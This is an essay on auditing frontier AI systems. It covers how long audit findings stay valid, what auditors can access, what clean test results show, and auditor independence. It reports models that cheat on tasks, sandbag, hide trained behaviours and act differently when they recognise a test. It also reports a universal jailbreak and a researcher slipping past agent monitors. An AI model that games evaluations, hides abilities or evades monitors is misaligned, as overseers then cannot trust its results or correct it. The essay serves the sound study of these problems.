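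Some less reputable sellers seem to substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers warn that an endpoint that passes may not stay consistent afterwards.

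Outsiders can't run *API-TAIL* on a closed model because they don't have its weights. An auditor with inside access could, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to make this kind of comparison at the second of their four assurance levels and above. Contracts are another obstacle for outsiders. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

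### When a finding expires

A finding should state its validity conditions, the facts that must remain true for it to hold. For a chatbot test, these would include the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing reviews according to how quickly each thing changes. They propose continuous automated monitoring for settings and API behaviour, which can change on any day. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, in addition to the reviews that follow new releases and serious incidents. Other schemes set fixed intervals. For example, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires retesting every quarter.

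A certificate could also be made to respond to changes in the system. In what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, it would automatically lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of its conditions fails, and stay that way until an auditor has reviewed the change. Companies would be expected to announce changes in advance, but they don't always know when a system has changed. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

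Monitoring can also raise too many alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to detect a real shift quickly while limiting false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. It seems sensible for an alarm to start a review and for the certificate to lapse only if the review confirms a relevant change.

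### Why nobody agrees on what is material

A material change is one large enough that an earlier conclusion may no longer hold. Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but AI has no common unit for the size of a change. The European Commission's guidance includes a threshold for substantial modifications based on computing power, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it applies mainly to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Other changes, such as giving a model access to the web, require no training. A series of updates that each look trivial may also together make a model much more dangerous.

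Companies don't want to pay for a new audit after every update, but people who rely on the audit would rather have too many reviews than an out-of-date assurance. A rule that penalised every change could also discourage companies from fixing safety problems quickly.

Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or tool would require an entry in a public log. This is more practical than a single definition of a "material" change, but the thresholds are only illustrative, and companies could keep behaviour steady on the test prompts while it changed elsewhere. A log entry also seems too little for a powerful new tool, unless the tool also triggers another duty. Auditors could reduce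 the problem by treating a change as material to a particular finding if it breaks one of that finding's validity conditions.

### One audit and two later changes

Suppose an auditor examines version 1 of a customer-service assistant in March. In April the company adds a tool that lets the assistant open web pages and submit forms, and in May it replaces the safety filter. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

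| Finding in March | After the new tool in April | After the new filter in May |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools or filters, the model scored below the auditor's limit on a biology test | Holds for the model alone, but no longer supports a claim about the assistant | No further effect |
| The assistant blocked 97% of harmful test requests | Lapses, because harmful instructions can now arrive through web pages | Needs a new test with the tool and filter together |
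| The assistant can't send customer data to outside websites | False | False unless tests show that the filter prevents it |
| Staff followed the release procedure for version 1 | True, but no evidence about the release of the tool | True, but no evidence about the release of the filter |
| Only 12 employees can copy the weights | Holds if the tool can't reach the weight storage | Holds if the filter doesn't change access to the storage |

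The 97% figure no longer applies, even if the May filter is stricter than the old one, because the new filter may miss requests that the old one caught. The auditor also can't test the filter without the tool and assume that the two are safe together. If the filter fixes an urgent problem, the company should install it immediately and mark the finding as awaiting review.

The auditor also has to find out about the changes. A monitor that only sends the letter "x" would probably detect the tool if the company described it in the system prompt, but it could easily miss a filter that acts only on harmful requests. The auditor would therefore also need the company's internal change log.

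## What auditors need to see and what their evidence can show

Auditors may ask a company for a change log, among other things, and what they can conclude depends on how much the company provides.

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, the activations (numbers the network computes while processing a prompt) and the gradients (which show how small changes to the input or weights would affect the output). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company built and runs its system.

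| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chatbot gave dangerous instructions in reply to this prompt | No prompt would make it do so |
| Gray-box, with token probabilities | The model would give this dangerous reply about once in 10,000 attempts | The model resists attacks designed with its gradients |
| White-box | Further training on dangerous material did not bring out this ability | Staff followed the safety policy |
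| Documents and logs | The company ran the required tests before release | The model has no dangerous ability that those tests missed |
| Staff | The engineers on duty know who can stop a release | The model is below the limit on a biology test |

These labels aren't standardised. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues place fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under gray-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They also count access to a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, as black-box, though the public never gets to use it. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see and do, rather than only give a label like "gray-box".

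Documents can reveal problems that no test of the finished model would, such as a decision to skip a safety check. But as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they describe the intended design, which may differ from the working system. The weakest documentary evidence is an attestation, a formal statement by the company. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI assuring METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An outsider can't check such an assurance without seeing those internal results.

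Auditors also need people who can explain the records. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who by Chiodo's own count has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff. Working on site can give them both records and staff. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The test produced findings that nobody could have learned from the model's public outputs. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

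### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor must guess which ones matter and may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The auditor also can't tell whether a reply is harmless because the model is safe or because a filter blocked a harmful reply. If the company knows the tests, it can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

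With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, and can fine-tune the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Interpretability tools, which examine what the model's activations represent, may also provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If its activations contained no information about whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless conversations. They acknowledge that these tools are imperfect.

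*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it works on any kind of model and gives concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee looks doubtful now that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

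Later experiments suggest that deeper access helps only if the auditor can use it well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and a tool that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The agent sometimes neglected a tool or couldn't separate its signal from noise.

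The experiment means that white-box access is weak evidence of a thorough audit unless the auditor also shows that its tools can find known problems. It only partly supports black-box access, though. The best tool feeds the model raw text without the usual chat format, which public chatbots generally don't allow. A more skilled investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that ran the agent, might also have got more out of the activations.

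### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. (A system with a true rate of 1% would pass all 300 about one time in twenty.)

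If people then use the system ten million times, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't establish that. To lower the bound to ten failures in ten million uses, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible for an automated check of short answers, but not if a biologist has to read every reply.

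The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the auditor notices every failure. If an auditor sends 30 prompts ten times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, the 300 runs amount to about 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. If the scoring catches only 80% of failures, the bound for 300 independent trials rises from 1% to 1.25%.

A bigger problem is that the result applies only to the kind of use the trials represent. Pollsters can generalise from 1,000 people because they choose them at random, but auditors usually write their own prompts or take them from a benchmark. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models disclose that they are AI, the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. AISI also found that only 31% of people ask directly in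 ambiguous situations, so 300 correct answers to "Are you an AI?" would provide little evidence about most of these conversations.

Auditors could sample real conversations instead, and Chiodo wants them to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, told Krywko that random samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Samples of real use seem best for estimating everyday errors, while purpose-built tests seem best for finding dangers that haven't yet occurred.

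Random sampling makes little sense for deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps looking for a prompt that works and then reuses it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a "universal jailbreak" that AISI's testers found for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards across the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. At $5 an attempt and a 1% success rate, each success costs $500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

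### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. When it is weak, an auditor can wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. They also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. In AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a report should describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

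Short deadlines also weaken elicitation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

A model may also conceal an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still worse than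 chance. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some of the honest ones, so the testers couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart.

Fine-tuning access is useful even when detection fails, because an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become doesn't need to know whether it is sandbagging or really lacks the ability. But the contest covered only five models, and people had deliberately trained them to underperform. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might be harder to fix.

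Scores can also be too high. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

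METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on evidence from the model's developer.

### Models that recognise tests

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" during a test of whether it would pander to a user's political views. A model that recognises a test might look safer than it is, either by deliberately doing badly when the test measures a dangerous ability or by behaving unusually well when it measures honesty.

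Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends, in 14% of samples. For GPT-5.5, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of such awareness in 52% of samples when the scenario suggested that high scores might block the model's release, and in none of the comparison samples. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as US models in a few months.

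Recognizing a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly despite the apparent threat to its release. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which recognition did affect the behavior of OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

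There is tentative evidence of a larger effect in a newer model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to a coding task telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and used a single test environment, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

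Companies don't always measure how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, its model Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the other results.

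Auditors have mostly detected whether a model recognises a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This method is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases and spoken recognition in 0.8%, according to Apollo. In work that Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues compared how 24 models treated ordinary users and a well-known Anthropic researcher. With the researcher, 22 of the models reported less confidence that they would act as they had said. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces, but their behaviour still shifted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable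 are weakening.

Evaluators have qualified their conclusions accordingly. Apollo wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in Apollo's tests than elsewhere. According to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI disclosed that they had the full chain of thought for three Claude models but not for GPT-5.

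METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more that they had learned to evade detection. This inference is reasonable, but it means that a behavioural test that finds little misbehaviour could indicate either a safer model or one that is better at hiding its faults. METR argues that only deep access to the company's internal systems can distinguish between the two.

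### Where OpenAI and outside evaluators differ

OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, asks evaluators to state whether a test is meant to show what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Evaluators should then choose a harness that fits the claim. A capability claim needs the strongest setup that a skilled user could plausibly build, while a comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model.

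The playbook also asks evaluators to report the budget and check for common distortions, including cheating, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks and contamination, in which the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and provides reasoning traces where it considers them necessary. These rules are sensible as long as evaluators can also build their own harnesses.

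A footnote in the playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, including what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Nine days earlier, Apollo and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, had proposed that evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, the activations, fine-tuning access and models with fewer safeguards. They also proposed that outside evaluators be able to do what a company's own testers can, such as suppressing a model's internal signs that it recognizes a test.

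Apollo has the better argument on misalignment, because researchers could only measure the effect on o3 by editing its reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. However, Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, and *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt how much activations would help today. For capability claims, good elicitation and a helpful-only model may matter more than access to activations.

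By September, Apollo Research was asking for evaluators to have more access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees, because some severe risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. As an example, Apollo cites a recent incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face and says that tests of the final model could not have caught it.

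### Why companies restrict access, and how they could share more

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and white-box access could make the weights easier to steal. Test transcripts may contain hazardous details about pathogens or ways around a filter. An auditor who works for several developers might carry trade secrets between them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting training data and weights.

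Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. An auditor could run white-box tests through a suitable API while the weights stay on the company's servers. Someone could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of outputs, so the company and the auditor need a way to settle disputes about particular requests. The auditor could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also suggest that auditors may leak less know-how than employees, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

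Brundage and colleagues add methods from company mergers, in which a "clean team" sees confidential material but stays out of decisions where that would create a conflict of interest. They also want secure test environments that stop the company from watching the auditor's tests, since it could otherwise train its models to pass them. Anthropic and AISI have tried out secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip where an auditor's tests can run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only with small systems that aren't in commercial use. On-site work is therefore more practical for large models for now, though it takes more staff time.

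If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim. Financial auditors already have standards for this. Auditors should at least say which conclusions they couldn't reach without the missing evidence.

Researchers who test systems without a company's invitation also face a legal obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Terms of service often prohibited the tests that safety researchers need to run, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish or sue people for good-faith testing. Brundage and colleagues want this protection to depend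 on following established best practices. Under such a rule, a researcher could be protected for reporting a flaw privately but would not be for selling it to criminals.

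## Who audits, who chooses the auditor and who pays

An auditor with excellent access may still write a lenient report if it would lose money, work or friends by writing a harsh one. Independence means having no such reason to be lenient. It consists of several conditions, any of which can fail separately.

The auditor should have no financial stake in the company. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning the company's shares and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. The auditor shouldn't review its own work. It also shouldn't depend on one client, because a firm that earns half its income from one developer can hardly afford to lose that developer's business. It needs to be free to report bad news, so the company can't edit the conclusions or withhold payment because of them.

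The auditor also shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill for future access. This matters especially in frontier AI, where developers mostly give outsiders access voluntarily and decide who will test the next model. A university lab that owns no shares, charges no fee and does no consulting may still soften a report because it wants to study next year's model.

### Why a chosen auditor may be lenient

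In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The argument that this makes auditors lenient has four premises: the auditor wants to be hired again, the company prefers a favourable report, the company can switch auditors, and outsiders can't easily tell a lenient report from an honest one. If all four are true, an auditor loses business by being strict and loses little by being lenient.

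Auditors clearly want repeat business, even when the contract fixes the fee in advance. It is less certain that companies prefer lenient auditors, since a developer that has to convince a sceptical insurer gains little from an auditor with a reputation for being soft. Switching auditors is harder when few firms can do the work, but a developer that now buys outside testing voluntarily can stop buying it.

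If outsiders can recognise leniency, a lenient auditor will lose its reputation and its opinion will be worth nothing to clients. But outsiders usually learn that an audit was too lenient only after something goes wrong, which may take years or never happen.

Letting a company choose its auditor can also produce lenient audits even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline system. If the company can consult all five and publish only an approval, its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

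*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on these ratings, and many top-rated securities turned out to contain risky mortgages.

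### A field experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the argument in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 such factories to a new system.

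Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so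 having more honest auditors can't fully explain the difference.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them. But the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The experiment also involved simple measurements. A second auditor can repeat a smokestack reading or rerun a benchmark, but would find it harder to check a judgement that a developer's overall risk is "low". Random assignment needs enough auditors who could all do the same job, which frontier AI doesn't yet have.

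Gujarat's auditors probably had less reputation to lose than a well-known AI evaluator does, so the effect on AI audits might be smaller. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. If nobody can act on an AI audit, more truthful reports may not make the systems safer.

### What financial auditing shows

Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore risked losing a lot of income if it upset Enron's managers. Some of its other work was also closely related to what it had to audit.

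Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times (2020), in *EY failed to check Wirecard bank statements for 3 years*, reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank directly. EY may have been less suspicious because it depended on Wirecard as a client, but poor checking would have been dangerous whoever paid the fee.

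Financial auditing also gives some reason to let auditees keep paying their auditors but add strong supervision. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

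Inspection hasn't made financial audits reliably good. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest US firms. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because the board picks many audits for their risk. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The rates are still high for a profession with detailed standards and decades of experience. AI auditing has no comparable figures because no such body inspects it.

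### Other ways to pay

A company could pay for its audit while someone else chooses the auditor, so that it can't pick a friendly firm. The alternatives to having the company pay the auditor directly also have weaknesses.

| Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, through a voluntary pooled fund | No company pays its own auditor directly | Companies can stop contributing |
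| Companies, through a compulsory levy | A company can't withdraw its money after a bad report | It needs a law, and whoever runs the fund has great power over auditors |
| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk they cover | They have little reason to care about harms they don't cover |
| Government | The auditor needs no money from the company | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
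| Philanthropy | The auditor can work without fees | Donations are unpredictable, and donors have their own views and investments |
| Large customers | They want to know whether the product works | Each customer gains by letting others pay |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary fund that frontier developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first share. The fund would be quick to set up, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body.

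Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows how independent a voluntary arrangement can be. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and can't take the money back. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the contracts with board members. This protects the board from sudden punishment, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

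Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund. Developers would pay fees in advance, based on how much auditing their models are likely to need. One body would decide which auditors are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Auditors would bid with a plan for the audit, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. If several auditors qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them.

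The developer could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but couldn't choose the replacement. The administrator would pay the auditor for completing agreed stages of the work, and never more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep money in reserve to repeat tests, and neither the developer nor the original auditor could block a repeat.

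This plan includes versions of the Gujarat reforms: independent assignment, central payment and repeat checks. It would remove most of a developer's direct influence over its auditor, but auditors might try to please the administrator instead. It also requires several institutions that don't yet exist. (Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, so the fund could benefit them.)

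Kalkar and colleagues use the PCAOB as a model for collecting the money, but its compulsory fees pay for overseeing auditors, not for the audits. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent for ordering an audit. It can require a financial firm to undergo and pay for a review by a "skilled person", whom either the regulator or the firm appoints. A regulator could do the same for AI without managing a fund, as long as it appointed the reviewer itself.

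Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they profit from measuring risk accurately. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage suggests that insurers could require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that rely on AI. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss and has little financial reason to pay for an audit to reduce the other 99%.

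Brundage and colleagues didn't recommend a particular model, because there was little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues found that frontier companies still choose and pay for their evaluations. A levy with independent assignment looks like the best long-term option for severe risks, since a developer couldn't escape an audit by withdrawing its money. For an ordinary hiring tool, a large levy system may cost more than it is worth, and it could be enough to have the vendor pay and to add random repeat checks.

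### AEF-1 and limits on conflicts of interest

The main existing standard for evaluators' independence is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. The other founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI.

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Payment can't depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They must be free to choose their methods. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, must stay out of the evaluation. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls the standard a "great start" but only an early "bronze standard", although AVERI staff helped to write it.

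Bak-Coleman (2026) is much more critical, arguing in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could be negotiating a well-paid job with the company while testing its model. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard makes evaluators disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

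A revised standard could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosure and prohibiting a few practices. Auditors' dependence on future access is harder to fix. As Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluation. A law could help by guaranteeing access for any qualified auditor, whatever its last report concluded.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, partly fills the gap on control. It says frontier companies shouldn't own or govern such evaluators or have other significant business with them. The letter appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt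 Claude. Unless that business is insignificant, the arrangement doesn't seem to meet the Forum's condition.

#### Revenue limits

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor paid equally by nine clients would get about 11% of its fees from each, and one paid equally by four would get 25%. The limit could be higher for AI, or auditors could also work for non-frontier AI companies. A revenue limit also doesn't address an auditor's dependence on developers for access, because access isn't counted as revenue.

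#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for an auditor and working for a company it audits, in either order. Auditors who can't join the company soon after an audit are less likely to use the audit to win a job there. Barring the company's recent employees from auditing it stops them from judging former colleagues or their own decisions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that senior financial auditors in the United States must wait one year before taking a senior financial role at a client. Senior bank examiners must similarly wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they examined. For people moving from industry into oversight, the EU criteria for independent AI experts cover the previous 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The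 Future of Life Institute (2026) considers the AI criteria too weak by comparison.

Longer cooling-off periods for former employees protect independence but exclude people with recent knowledge of how frontier developers work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor while someone else leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only, and suggest having lead auditors sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

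### Who would oversee the auditors

Rules for auditors need an enforcer, and Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB for AI. It would develop auditing standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and revoke the credentials of bad ones. Some US states are setting up registers and licences for auditors, but a licence shows only that an auditor was qualified when it applied.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body could review finished audits, choosing some at random and others because they were high-stakes or had attracted credible complaints. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the auditor would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An auditor with serious or repeated failures would be barred from new work. Neither the body nor its staff should carry out audits, since they might then have to review their own work.

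The overseer also needs protection from conflicts of interest. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. An AI overseer would be at particular risk because it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the labs.

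### Competence and the small pool of experts

An independent auditor who doesn't understand the system is easy to mislead. Frontier audits need people who know about model testing, security and company governance, and sometimes specialists in fields like biology. Few people combine these skills, and Kahn reports that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form "dream teams" with people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Such teams are probably the best short-term solution, but each still needs a leader who can tell when one specialist's finding undermines another's. Desai similarly says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

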